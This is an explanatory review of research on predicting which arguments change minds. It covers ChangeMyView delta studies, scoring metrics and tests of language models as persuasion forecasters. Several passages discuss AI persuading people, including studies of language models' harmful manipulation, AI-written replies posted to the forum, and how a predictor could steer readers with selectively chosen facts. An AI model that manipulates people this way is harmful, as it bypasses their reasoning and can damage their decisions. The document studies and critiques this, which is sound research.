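# Predicting which arguments change people's minds, and the risk that the same skill is used to manipulate them

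## What does it mean to predict that an argument will change a mind?

A persuasion predictor is a model that forecasts how far a message will move a reader's view, sometimes using facts about the reader. Researchers build these models mainly from debate forums where people say publicly that a reply changed their mind, and from experiments that measure people's opinions before and after they read a message or hold a conversation. The best-known forum is ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where users post an opinion, give their reasons and invite strangers to argue them out of it.

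In one exchange there, reprinted in *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), the poster believed that drivers should be free to choose any speed outside places like school and work zones, as long as they do not drive recklessly. One challenger argued in a numbered list that without a speed standard nobody can say what counts as reckless, that judging when to pass other cars gets harder, and that courts and insurers could not settle who caused a crash. Another asked the poster to picture drivers who want to go 35 and 65 miles per hour on the same road, and described coming up behind a car doing 40 on the highway with barely time to react. This challenger argued that speed limits protect people because drivers then know what to expect of each other. The second reply changed the poster's mind, but the first did not.

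A predictor sees the text of such an exchange but not the outcome, and its task varies between studies. Tan and colleagues gave their model two replies to the same post and had it pick the successful one. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) the post and a single reply, and asked for a yes or no on whether the reply succeeded. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, cut discussions off at a random point and had a language model rate from 1 to 10 whether the poster would change their mind, then converted the rating into a probability. The predictor has little else to use besides the text because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the ChangeMyView data contain no record of the poster's values or background.

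AI researchers want these forecasts mainly because deliberation, the process of weighing arguments and evidence before reaching a judgement, is slow, and studying it requires willing participants. A model that predicts people's final judgements could stand in for them, and researchers already use language models this way to simulate elections, online debate and collective decisions. Some hope to use such a model when supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. All of these uses assume that the model's judgements change when people's would, an assumption Chen and colleagues set out to test.

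### Four different targets

"Changing a mind" can refer to at least four measurable outcomes, and an argument can do well on one and badly on another.

The easiest data to collect are people's opinions of whether an argument is convincing. *Persuasion Index* (2026) draws on a dataset of 11,650 pairs of short arguments in which crowd workers marked the more convincing one. A related IBM dataset, which Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025) analyse in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, holds 5,300 arguments of at most 36 words. For each argument, 15 to 17 annotators set their own opinion aside and answered whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech. The score is the share who said yes. Neither task required people to hold a view on the question or to change it. Quensel and colleagues compared the IBM scores with outcomes on ChangeMyView and found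 that personal stories and hedges (words like "probably") had contrasting effects on the two. The datasets also differ in length, topic and setting, so the contrast cannot all come from the choice of target, but it is still a reason not to treat a rating as a substitute for a changed mind.

When a judge or audience decides which side won a debate, they are comparing two performances. A listener can think the speaker in favour of a tax debated better and still oppose the tax. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) separates two meanings of winning by ranking 22 debaters twice, once with an automated procedure that adjudicates on logical grounds and once from crowd workers' judgements of rhetorical appeal. The crowd workers agreed with one another only a little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.188, where 1 means judges always agree and 0 means they agree no more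 than chance. The rankings pooled from many such judgements were still stable. A predictor could therefore match the pooled ranking closely and still predict individual listeners' judgements poorly.

On ChangeMyView, the original poster reports whether an argument has changed their mind. If it has, they reply to the successful comment with a delta (∆) and explain how and why their view shifted. An automated account called DeltaBot confirms the award. The forum's rules let any user award a delta (The Next Web, 2019), but Tan and colleagues count only those from the original poster. Posters must give their reasons in at least 500 characters and answer challengers promptly, so they have volunteered to have their views challenged. Even so, about 70% of the threads with at least ten replies from challengers ended without a delta.

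A delta doesn't show how much a view has changed. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish full reversals of view from modifications and from concessions that the other side has a point, but all three can earn a delta. The Next Web describes a thread about obesity and hospital treatment in which the poster awarded a delta while writing that the comment spoke to "a small part" of the view. The absence of a delta is even harder to interpret. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) notes that people may shift partway, or shift without acknowledging it. In the data of Chen and colleagues, a reply that won the poster over only after further back-and-forth could be counted as a failure. A model trained on deltas therefore learns to predict a public acknowledgement, which usually but not always accompanies a change of view.

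Researchers who can question people directly use a finer scale. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants rate their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader who argues against their leaning, and rate it again. The measure of change is

(rating after − rating before) × *s*,

where *s* is 1 if the persuader argued for the proposition and −1 if the persuader argued against it. Someone who moves from 30 to 42 under a persuader who argues in favour scores +12, and someone who moves from 80 to 70 under one who argues against scores +10. (The paper calls this quantity "persuasion delta", which has nothing to do with the Reddit mark.) A score of this kind has a weakness that matters later. People's ratings wobble. Somebody whose usual answer is 30 but who happens to click 20 will tend to drift back upwards, and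 since the persuader always argues away from the starting answer, the drift counts as persuasion.

A control group deals with that problem. People are randomly assigned either to receive a message or conversation or not to, and its persuasive effect is the average difference in opinion between the two groups, in points on the 0–100 scale. Drift and the effect of answering the same question twice are the same in both groups, so they cancel. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment of this type by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, in which more than 42,000 people discussed politics with language models and moved by an average of about 10 points relative to a control group. The average would be the same if everybody moved 10 points or if one person in five moved 50 and the rest did not move, and nobody can observe the same person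 both with and without the conversation.

The size of the effect also depends on what the control group does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants. Some participants discussed a question of policy, finance or health with a language model for at least five turns, while others were given information cards to turn over, which the researchers had chosen to favour one option. The results therefore measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and comparing the conversation with no information at all might well show a larger effect.

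### How to score a forecast

Suppose a predictor forecasts the share of readers who will report a changed view after reading each of four messages. Researchers then show each message to 100 different people.

| Message | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 40% |

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that are correct, and it means little unless we know how accurate guessing would be. Four messages make six pairs. The predictor picks the stronger message in every pair except B and C, so its accuracy is 83%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Tan and colleagues report this kind of score. Yes-or-no forecasts about single readers have a different baseline. Of the 400 readers, 100 changed their view, so a model that always predicts "no" is right 75% of the time, even though it cannot tell which readers will change their view. Chen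 and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement between forecast and outcome, then divides the result by the largest possible gain over chance. The model that always predicts "no" gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect model gets 1.

Correlation measures whether higher forecasts go with higher outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the example it is 0.8, which is strong. But every forecast is too high, by 30 points on average, and adding another 20 points to each would not change the correlation.

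The overshoot is a failure of calibration. Forecasts are well calibrated when, for example, events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. Freeborn and colleagues score their probabilities with the Brier score, which is sensitive to calibration. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with a changed view counted as 1 and an unchanged one as 0, so lower is better. Over the 400 readers, the predictor's Brier score is 0.27. A forecaster who had never read the messages and said 25% for everyone would score 0.19. The Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the two scores, is about −0.44 for this predictor. The negative value means that its probabilities are less accurate than the constant guess. Subtracting 30 percentage points from each forecast lowers the Brier score to 0.18, slightly better than the constant guess.

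So the same forecasts can look good or bad depending on their use. A campaign needs calibrated forecasts to know how many people it will persuade, but not to choose the most effective message, since D ranks first either way.

It also matters whether the correlation is calculated across messages, as in the example, or across people. Studies sometimes report a correlation across people, for instance between how convincing each reader finds a message and how far that reader's opinion moves. That correlation can be high merely because some readers give generous ratings and are also easily persuaded, and it doesn't show which of two messages works better.

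### Persuasion, manipulation and steering

None of these measurements depends on how the change came about. A lie and a good argument that each move people 10 points have the same persuasive effect. Akbulut and colleagues study manipulation, but they call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because the shift they record may come from manipulation or from a good argument.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" broadly to mean influence on a belief or action that the person could in principle resist. This includes rational persuasion, which provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Simon reserves "persuasion" for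 the honest kind. Both usages make much the same distinction between offering people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulating them by deception or by bypassing their reasoning.

El-Sayed and colleagues give a mechanism-based account, which examines the means of influence before the result. On their account, manipulation is harmful as a process even if the decision turns out well, because it disregards the person's ability to decide. Rational persuasion is not harmful in this way, but it can still end badly, as when someone gives good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. They rank the mechanisms by the risk of harm in the process. Deception and manipulative strategies such as fearmongering rank highest, and personalisation, the use of facts about an individual to fit the message to them, ranks lowest. They admit that manipulation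 and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice, because a single conversation often contains both.

Steering is choosing what people see so that they reach a conclusion picked in advance. It cuts across the other distinction, since a person can steer with lies or with nothing but sound arguments. (Akbulut and colleagues use the same word for instructions that tell a model how to behave.)

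Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, rejects the common idea, also found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that manipulation means influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. House buyers may know why the estate agent baked cookies before the viewing, but the smell is still manipulative. On Klenk's view, influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and the method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the other person. This does not require an intent to trick anyone. His example is a website owner who lets software test several page designs and automatically install the one that sells most. If that design happens to trap customers, the owner has manipulated them through indifference.

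The two accounts differ on facts that are true but one-sided. Suppose a campaign for lower speed limits shows a reader three accurate crash statistics and leaves out two equally accurate ones that point the other way. Each statistic is a relevant fact, which is what rational persuasion consists of. But El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways of altering the environment in which people choose, because it can draw attention away from facts that matter more. They rate that whole group of mechanisms as intermediate risk. Whether the campaign manipulates the reader then depends on how much the omission damages the reader's decision, and the damage is presumably smaller if an opponent is about to supply the missing figures.

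Under Klenk's definition, whether the selection is manipulative depends on why the campaign chose those three facts. If it picked them as the best reasons for its view, the selection may be partisan without being manipulative. If it picked them because a predictor gave them the highest forecast, and would just as readily have sent a photograph of a wrecked car, the selection is manipulative, even though the reader receives the same text. Both cases are steering. To apply the definition of El-Sayed and colleagues, an outside checker needs to know which facts the campaign left out, while applying Klenk's requires knowing how the campaign chose the facts it included.

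## What do online debate forums show about arguments that succeed?

A campaign can use a predictor to choose its facts only if the text of arguments that change minds differs from the text of arguments that don't. Tan and colleagues were the first to search for such differences on a large scale. They collected ChangeMyView discussions from the forum's opening in January 2013 to August 2015 and built their models on 18,363 of them, which contain about 1.1 million posts and replies. They kept another 2,263 discussions, from the last four months, for one final test.

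### Timing and persistence

Tan and colleagues first examined when challengers entered a thread, without considering their wording. In threads with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early arrivals still did better when the analysis included only first-time participants, so the advantage was not just due to experienced users arriving earlier.

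Challengers who went back and forth with the poster a little were more likely to earn a delta, but those who did so at length almost never earned one. About 1 in 3,000 of those who replied five times succeeded, and none of the 129 who replied six or more times did. An argument that works tends to end the exchange, so long exchanges are mostly ones in which earlier replies had already failed to persuade the poster, and the low success rate doesn't show that persistence backfires.

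Posters with more challengers were more likely to change their view, though each extra challenger made less difference. Several people pursuing the same line of argument succeeded less often than one person alone, even with the same number of replies. The extra people may have added nothing, or weak opening arguments may attract more people.

### Two replies to one post

To study wording, Tan and colleagues had their model pick the successful reply from two replies to the same post, so that the topic would be the same for both. In their data, views about food and books were among the easiest to change and views about government among the hardest. A model trained to separate all the forum's successful replies from all the unsuccessful ones could learn that "eat" and "meat" go with success. It would then beat chance on new threads without having learned anything about how to argue.

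Pairing removes this shortcut. Suppose a reply's chance *p* of winning a delta depends partly on the post it answers and partly on the reply itself:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* · *x*

Here *a* covers everything about the poster and the topic, *x* is a feature of the reply, such as its number of links, and *b* is the weight of that feature. Take two replies to the same post, with chances *p*₁ and *p*₂, and treat their outcomes as otherwise independent. If exactly one of them won, the odds that it was reply 1 are

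*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁)) = exp(*b* · (*x*₁ − *x*₂)).

The term *a* cancels because a poster's readiness to award deltas raises or lowers both replies' chances together. Knowing it therefore doesn't help predict which reply wins, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from differences between the replies.

Differences between posters don't fully cancel out if different things persuade them. For example, a poster's love of statistics favors only the reply that includes them. Tan and colleagues could capture a little of this, because some of their features measure how a reply relates to the post.

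Because two replies to the same post can still make quite different points, the researchers paired each winning reply with the losing reply whose vocabulary was most similar. They measured similarity as the share of the pair's distinct words that appear in both replies, leaving out very common words. This makes the paired replies more likely to argue along the same lines and differ in presentation. The researchers dropped opening replies of fewer than 50 words to avoid requests for clarification. They also required at least three failed attempts before the poster's last comment, so that the poster had probably seen some of the losing replies. This left 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for the test.

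Pairing does not control for who wrote a reply, when it arrived or how long it is. Arrival order alone predicted the winning reply in 54.3% of the training pairs, and length was a better predictor.

### What the winning replies had in common

Winning replies were longer, as in the speed-limit exchange. A model given only the word counts of the two opening replies picked the winner in 60% of the test pairs. Given the word count of everything each challenger wrote in the exchange, it was right in 66%. A model given the words each opening reply contained was right in 59.6%, no better than the model given only their word counts.

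The most useful predictors of a reply's success came from comparing it with the post. Winning replies shared a smaller fraction of their content words with the post than losing replies did, and a larger fraction of their function words, such as "the" and "of". Low overlap in content words predicted success better than any other feature. Tan and colleagues are inclined to think that new content words may bring in information or a perspective the poster had not considered.

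With the overlap features alone, the model picked the right opening reply in 65.1% of pairs. The margin of error on 807 pairs is about 3 points, so the gain over counting words is modest. However, the gain does not seem to come from differences in length. When the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, word count could no longer distinguish the replies, but the overlap features still reached about 64%.

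Winning arguments also contained more links, more hedges and calmer language. Links and calm wording still distinguished them after the texts were truncated, but hedges did not, though truncation may have removed some hedges. Adding all the style features to the overlap features barely improved predictions of which arguments won.

### Is the poster open to change at all?

Tan and colleagues then tried to predict from the post alone whether its author would award a delta to anyone. They used only posts that had drawn at least ten challengers, so that a lack of effort by challengers could not explain why a poster's view stayed the same. Posters who wrote "I" changed their views more often than posters who wrote "we". Calm wording and more paragraphs were also more common among posters who changed their views, while words like "anyone", "certain" and "nothing" were more common among those who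 didn't.

These signs hardly helped. The best model reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.54. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a pilot study, people who read two posts and guessed which author had changed their view did no better than chance. Tan wrote in a blog post about the project that a simpler model got 0.531, and noted that the test posts were newer than the training posts and that the community had shifted in between. That shift may partly explain the weak results. Whether a poster gives a delta also depends on who happens to reply, which may be another reason.

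### Models that read arguments in order

The overlap features do not depend on the order of the sentences in a reply. Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, tested whether the order of an argument also helps predict whether it persuades. Their neural network processed a reply one sentence at a time. For each sentence, it received the words, a label for the kind of situation described, and a label for the relation to the previous sentence, such as cause or concession.

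This network combined with the overlap features was correct on 69.0% of the pairs using opening replies and 71.9% using full exchanges, compared with 65.2% and 69.2% for the overlap features alone. To isolate the effect of order, Hidey and McKeown replaced the part of the network that reads in sequence with a weighted average of the sentences. This lowered the AUC from 0.755 to 0.732 on a related task, judging single replies. They call order "crucial", which seems strong for a drop of 0.023, although the relation labels stayed in and still carried some information about order.

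They also gave 200 of the discussions to crowd workers, who had to spend at least five minutes on each and justify their answers. The workers' majority vote picked the winner in 54.8% of pairs, compared with 72.0% for the model on the same discussions. The workers had no training in persuasion and the model had been trained on thousands of examples, so Hidey and McKeown claim only to have beaten novices. The model was right in 80% of pairs on social issues but only 64% on what laws governments should pass, perhaps because policy arguments depend on facts it lacked.

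Guo, Zhang and Singh (2020), in *In Opinion Holders' Shoes*, examined the discussion around a reply as well as the reply itself. In one thread, a poster they call Alice complained about random encounters, the surprise fights in games like *Final Fantasy*. Bob answered that the feature had survived because people liked it, but Alice ignored this. Others argued with her about whether such fights are addictive. Then Ella said that people who like gambling enjoy that sort of thing, and Alice changed her view. Guo and colleagues read this as influence building up over several comments. The thread fits that reading, but Ella's comparison with gambling may simply have been a better version of Bob's point.

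Their model predicts whether each comment in a thread won a delta, taking neighbouring comments into account. The test set had 59,161 comments, of which about 2% had won one. The AUC was 0.87 on whole threads and 0.90 when the researchers split each thread into rounds at the poster's replies. A standard model that used the same features but scored each comment separately got 0.86. Most of the performance therefore came from the features, and the comment's position in the thread had by far the largest weight. The model also used information from the finished discussion, including its final length. It can help to locate a change of view afterwards, which is easier than forecasting one during the discussion.

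When successes are rare, a model with an AUC of 0.90 can still be wrong about most of the comments it flags. If 20 of 1,000 comments earned deltas, and a model flagged 16 of those 20 along with a tenth of the rest, 86% of its 114 flags would be wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore also report average precision. For each comment that earned a delta, this measure takes the share of delta winners among the comments ranked at or above it, then averages those shares. Random ranking gives 0.02 on their data, while the model got 0.23 on whole threads and 0.27 on the split ones.

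### Stories and concessions

Other researchers have studied which kinds of content are associated with success, without trying to predict deltas on new threads. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) had seven students label 620 ChangeMyView texts for storytelling. They trained classifiers on those labels, applied them to 963,253 comments, and estimated how the odds of a delta vary with the story score, adjusting for comment length and for differences between individual challengers and posters.

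A story score one standard deviation higher was associated with 57% higher odds of winning a delta. About 1.1% of comments in the collection won one, and the increase would raise that chance to roughly 1.8%. Curiosity, meaning that the text leaves the reader wanting a missing piece of what happened, had the strongest link, with 82% higher odds. Surprise had a slightly negative link when the researchers scored it by degree and a clearly positive one when they recorded only whether it was present, so the findings on surprise are weak evidence.

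Two earlier analyses of the forum, one by the same four researchers, had found no strong link between stories and deltas. Nabhani and colleagues stress the advantage of grading stories by degree, but a yes-or-no version of their new score was also associated with more deltas, so grading can't fully explain the different result. Their classifier may also label different comments as stories than the earlier analyses did. The study didn't pair successful comments with unsuccessful ones, and its comparison group includes questions and passing remarks. Adjusting for length may not fully remove the difference between a passing remark and a serious attempt to persuade.

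Freeborn and colleagues had language models forecast deltas, and also labelled replies for ten rhetorical strategies. Conceding a point and showing empathy were associated with success, while challenging the poster's assumptions and changing the subject were associated with failure. Appeals to logic and evidence were also associated with failure, but more weakly. This is in some tension with Tan and colleagues' finding that winning replies contain more links, although a link is only a rough sign of evidence and the two studies compare different sets of replies.

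### Why the scores cannot be compared

| Study | Task | Share of successes in the test | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Pick the winner of two similar opening replies | 50% | Accuracy 65.1% | 50% |
| Hidey and McKeown | Pick the winner of two similar full exchanges | 50% | Accuracy 71.9% | 50% |
| Hidey and McKeown | Judge one challenger's full set of replies | 26% | AUC 0.82 | 0.5 |
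| Hidey and McKeown | Judge the post without any replies | Not reported | AUC 0.57 | 0.5 |
| Guo and colleagues | Find the winning comments in a finished thread, split into rounds | 2% | AUC 0.90; average precision 0.27 | 0.5; 0.02 |

Hidey and McKeown's three scores come from closely related models on the same forum data, but they range from 0.57 to 0.82 because the questions differ. The table's range from 65% to 90% is therefore not a reliable sign of progress.

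The 71.9% accuracy on pairs and the 0.82 AUC both give the chance of ranking a success above a failure. In the pairs, the failure is a similar argument addressed to the same person. For the AUC, it can come from any thread, so the model can use the topic and the poster's openness, which are the same within a pair. The model can also raise its AUC by rejecting one-sentence replies, many of which are only clarifying questions. Accuracy on this unpaired task is even more misleading. The model classified 81.0% of the full sets of replies correctly, but answering "no" every time would have been correct for 74.5%.

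The success rate in a study, and so how hard its task looks, depends on whether it includes comments that the poster ignored. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers nine years of social and political threads, in which 38,165 of about 3.7 million comments, or 1%, won a delta. The poster answered another 504,550 without awarding a delta, so the success rate among answered comments was 7%.

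Human judges' accuracy also depends on the task. The crowd workers who judged matched pairs were right 54.8% of the time, which is close to guessing. Guo and colleagues had 29 US military reservists rate the persuasiveness of every comment in a set of threads, and those ratings predicted deltas with an AUC of 0.77. The reservists probably had an easier task rather than better judgment, because whole threads include many comments that nobody would expect to change a mind. Across all those comments, the correlation between average rating and delta was only 0.16, partly because deltas are rare and partly because the reservists gave high ratings to many more comments than the posters rewarded.

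These studies share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hidey and McKeown, Guo and colleagues, Nabhani and colleagues, and Freeborn and colleagues all used the discussions that Tan and colleagues collected. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) used them too, although by then the forum had grown from about 211,000 subscribers in the original study to more than 3 million users. A habit peculiar to the early community could appear in all their results.

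### What the records leave out

Nobody assigned the replies at random, and Tan and colleagues say they claim no causal explanation for any of their findings. People who add links, for example, may be persuasive because they know more about the subject, so adding a link to a weak reply might do nothing. Pairing replies does not solve this, because the two replies have different authors. Concessions raise a similar problem, since a challenger may find it easier to concede something to a poster who has already softened. A model can still forecast well despite these problems, but they matter to anyone who wants to use the forecast to decide what to write. Researchers at the University of Zurich later experimented on the forum with AI-written replies, but the data used to build these models contain only what users chose to post.

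Challengers also choose which posts to answer, which makes it hard to tell whether they improve with practice. On ChangeMyView, people who have made more attempts succeed more often, but Tan and colleagues found that the success rate of users with at least 16 attempts did not rise over time. These users may have been good from the start, or they may have improved and moved on to harder posts. Researchers would have to assign challengers to posts to find out which explanation is right.

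The posters have asked to be challenged. Freeborn and colleagues add that these posters are fluent in English and inclined to argue in good faith, and that polarising political topics and issues from outside the West are under-represented. The posters are also unusually active. Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* that they took part in 107 Reddit communities on average, compared with 46 for users of AskReddit, a general question-and-answer board. Arguments that persuade these posters may not persuade someone who sees a political message without having asked for it.

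A delta may mark only a small concession. In a thread that Hidey and McKeown reprint, a poster who thought nations neither real nor useful gave a delta partly for points they could not answer, which falls short of believing the opposite. Dutta, Das and Chakraborty (2019) observe in *Changing Views* that other posters change their minds without saying so, and that only they could know. Two replies with the same effect can therefore carry opposite labels, which limits how well any model can score.

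### Does behaviour change after a delta?

If deltas marked deep changes of view, people might act differently after giving one. Petruzzellis and colleagues compared 13,871 posters who had awarded a delta with 15,026 who had not. They looked at which of 51 political and social Reddit communities each person commented in, in the year before the post and the year after, and counted how many the person had joined and left.

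Overall, people who had given a delta were no more likely to join or leave communities than people who had not, but in seven of the 51 communities they were. The clearest case was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, which people were roughly 20% more likely to leave after giving a delta. That effect is hard to attribute to the delta because it seems to coincide with Reddit restricting and eventually banning the forum. Elsewhere, joining and leaving tended to rise together, so a delta did little to predict which of the two someone would do.

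Posting on ChangeMyView at all made more difference. Its posters had about 1.5 times the odds of changing communities compared with AskReddit users matched on past activity. But people who seek out debate may be more likely to change communities anyway, and matching on activity would not account for that.

Joining and leaving communities is a crude measure of conviction. Someone persuaded to support speed limits, for example, has no obvious reason to leave a forum for political jokes. The lack of an overall difference is therefore weak evidence that the changes of view marked by deltas are shallow, though the forum records also contain no good evidence that they are deep.

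## How well do language models forecast which argument will persuade?

Tan and colleagues, and the researchers who followed them, trained their models on thousands of exchanges labelled with the outcome. Without any such training, researchers can give a large language model an argument and ask whether it will persuade. This makes forecasts easy to produce, even on topics where nobody has collected examples, but most of the scores published since 2024 are modest.

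### Debate votes in 2024

Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test on 833 political debates from debate.org, a site that has since closed (*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, 2024). In each debate, two users argued for and against a proposition over several rounds, and other users voted. Voters recorded which side argued more convincingly and which side they agreed with before and after the debate. They could answer each question with a tie.

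Four language models then predicted these answers. For the first question, their input was the debate. For the second, it was only the proposition and a list of the voter's traits, such as education, party and religion. For the third, it was both the debate and the traits.

| What the model predicts | GPT-4 | People | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side most voters found more convincing | 60.5% | 60.7% (a single voter) | 33.3% |
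| A voter's stance before the debate | 42.8% | 39.3% (crowdworkers) | 33.3% |
| A voter's stance after the debate | 44.4% | 39.9% (crowdworkers) | 33.3% |

The last two rows cover 751 votes in debates on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, for which crowdworkers did the same prediction task as the models.

Rescala and colleagues conclude that the models do as well as people, but the people they were compared with did poorly. The 60.7% is how often one voter's verdict matched the majority verdict on the same debate. Those voters were giving their own opinions, so the figure measures how much voters agree, not how well a person could predict the majority. The crowdworkers were trying to predict, but they were strangers working from a short profile, and they beat random guessing by less than 7 points. GPT-4's 44.4% is about a sixth of the way from random guessing to perfect prediction,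 and its margin of error overlaps with the crowdworkers'. A conventional classifier trained on the voters' traits predicted their stances before the debate correctly at least 55% of the time, so the profiles contained information that both GPT-4 and the crowdworkers missed.

The third task is also a weak measure of persuasion. Someone who opposes the death penalty before a debate will usually oppose it afterwards, so a model can score well by guessing the voter's politics and ignoring the arguments. GPT-4 scored 42.8% when it predicted voters' stances before the debate, without reading it, and 44.4% when it predicted their stances after the debate, having read it. The difference is well within the margin of error. A stricter test would score the model only on voters who switched sides.

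### Forecasts of deltas in 2025 and 2026

Deltas avoid that problem because they mark a change of view. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, reused the matched pairs of ChangeMyView replies that Tan and colleagues had built, including the same test pairs. They first asked three language models directly which reply in each pair was more persuasive. The best model, LLaMA3-70B, picked the winner in 64.9% of pairs, compared with 65.1% for the word-overlap features of 2016. Gemma2-9B scored 56.9%, which is worse than comparing the lengths of the two replies.

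Hoang and colleagues then had the same models rate each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as how well it holds attention, how likely people are to share it, and how interesting it would be if true. A random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, learned from the training pairs how these ratings relate to deltas. Its inputs also included an estimate of belief change, calculated from the ratings with a formula fitted to earlier experiments on people.

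| Language model | Asked directly | Ratings passed to a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 64.9% | 73.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 61.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 56.9% | 82.3% |

Some improvement is plausible, because a language model may identify the qualities that matter without weighting them as ChangeMyView posters do, and the forest can learn those weights. The 82.3% is harder to believe, because it comes from the model that was worst at picking winning arguments and is 13 points above what Hidey and McKeown's network achieved on opening replies.

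One possible explanation is that the order of the replies leaked the answer. Each model rated both replies in a single prompt, and Hoang and colleagues do not report shuffling them. If the winning reply always came first, and the model tended to give the first reply a slightly higher mark for attention, the forest would learn to use the higher mark to pick the winner. Its accuracy would rise even if the marks had nothing to do with persuasiveness. Until someone repeats the test with the order randomised, the 73% figures are the safer guide to what the method might add, though they could suffer from the same problem.

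The truthfulness rating was among the least useful inputs to the random forest. Hoang and colleagues suggest that replies on the forum may vary little in accuracy. Whatever the reason, a predictor built this way would hardly lower its forecast for a gripping reply that was false.

Freeborn and colleagues gave two versions of Llama 3.1 a harder task, which was to forecast a delta partway through a discussion. The larger model had a Brier score of 0.312 and a skill score of −0.35, and the smaller one had 0.282 and −0.22. After the researchers rescaled the outputs using a small amount of data, the Brier scores fell to 0.238 and 0.236. The skill scores rose to −0.03 and −0.02, still slightly worse than always forecasting the average rate.

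The same forecasts look much better when measured by F1, which combines the share of predicted deltas that occurred with the share of actual deltas that the model predicted. The larger model's F1 after rescaling was 0.776, where 1 is perfect. But the published scores imply that the constant forecast had a Brier score of about 0.231. If a fraction *p* of discussions ended in a delta, that score equals *p*(1 − *p*), so *p* must be about 0.36 or 0.64. A model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.78 when *p* is 0.64. The larger model's F1 may therefore reflect only a tendency to predict deltas. If *p* was 0.36, an F1 of 0.776 would show real forecasting ability, but that would be hard to reconcile with the negative skill score.

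In the most recent of these tests, in August 2026, Chen and colleagues showed eight models, including GPT-5.5, 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one unsuccessful, presenting each reply separately. In the main test, the model played the poster and decided whether the reply had changed "its" view. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half the replies had succeeded, accuracy is (1 + kappa)/2, so the models were right between 54% and 59% of the time. Judging replies singly is harder than choosing between two, and Hidey and McKeown's crowd workers were right only 54.8% of the time even with pairs, so GPT-5.5 may well be as good as an untrained person, though its forecasts are still weak.

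The number of successes a model predicted depended heavily on how the question was framed. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the poster, but as an observer it predicted that the poster would accept only about 20% of the same replies. Its accuracy was nearly the same in both roles, at 54% as the poster and 53% as an observer. All eight models predicted fewer successes as observers. A campaign using a model to estimate how many people a message would win over could therefore get very different estimates by rewording the prompt.

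The models and the posters also responded to different features of the text. Replies that brought in new vocabulary won more deltas from posters, consistent with Tan and colleagues' overlap finding, but the models accepted such replies less often. Purely emotional replies persuaded posters 42% of the time and the models 24% of the time, though there were only about 60 such replies. The models' answers were considerably closer to one another than to the posters', so averaging them would leave much of the error in place. Combining answers worked better for Rescala and colleagues, whose four older models disagreed a good deal about voters' stances. It raised accuracy on stances after the debate to 46.9%.

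### Simulated readers

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, from June 2026, simulates how a reader's view changes during a conversation, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't show. The simulated reader has several beliefs related to the main proposition. If the proposition is that social media make people stupid, one of these might be that short videos reduce attention span. Whenever the persuader sends a message, a language model splits it into claims and judges which beliefs each claim affects. A fixed rule strengthens or weakens those beliefs, which in turn changes the reader's belief in the main proposition. A language model then writes the reader's reply.

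To test this, the researchers had 76 people discuss one proposition and rate the related beliefs before and after. They started the simulator from a participant's initial beliefs and compared the final beliefs it predicted with those of a real person who had begun in the same range. The average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.145 for an ordinary language model told to play the reader, and 0.151 when another person's beliefs served as the forecast. The researchers treat these small differences as preliminary evidence.

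The human figure is also easier to beat than it sounds, at least if it compares one individual with another. Two people who start from the same place often end up on opposite sides of the average, so the gap between them is typically larger than the gap between one person and the average, by a factor of √2 if outcomes follow a bell curve. A forecaster who knew only the average outcome for people in that range would then have an error of about 0.151/√2, or 0.107, which is lower than any simulator achieved.

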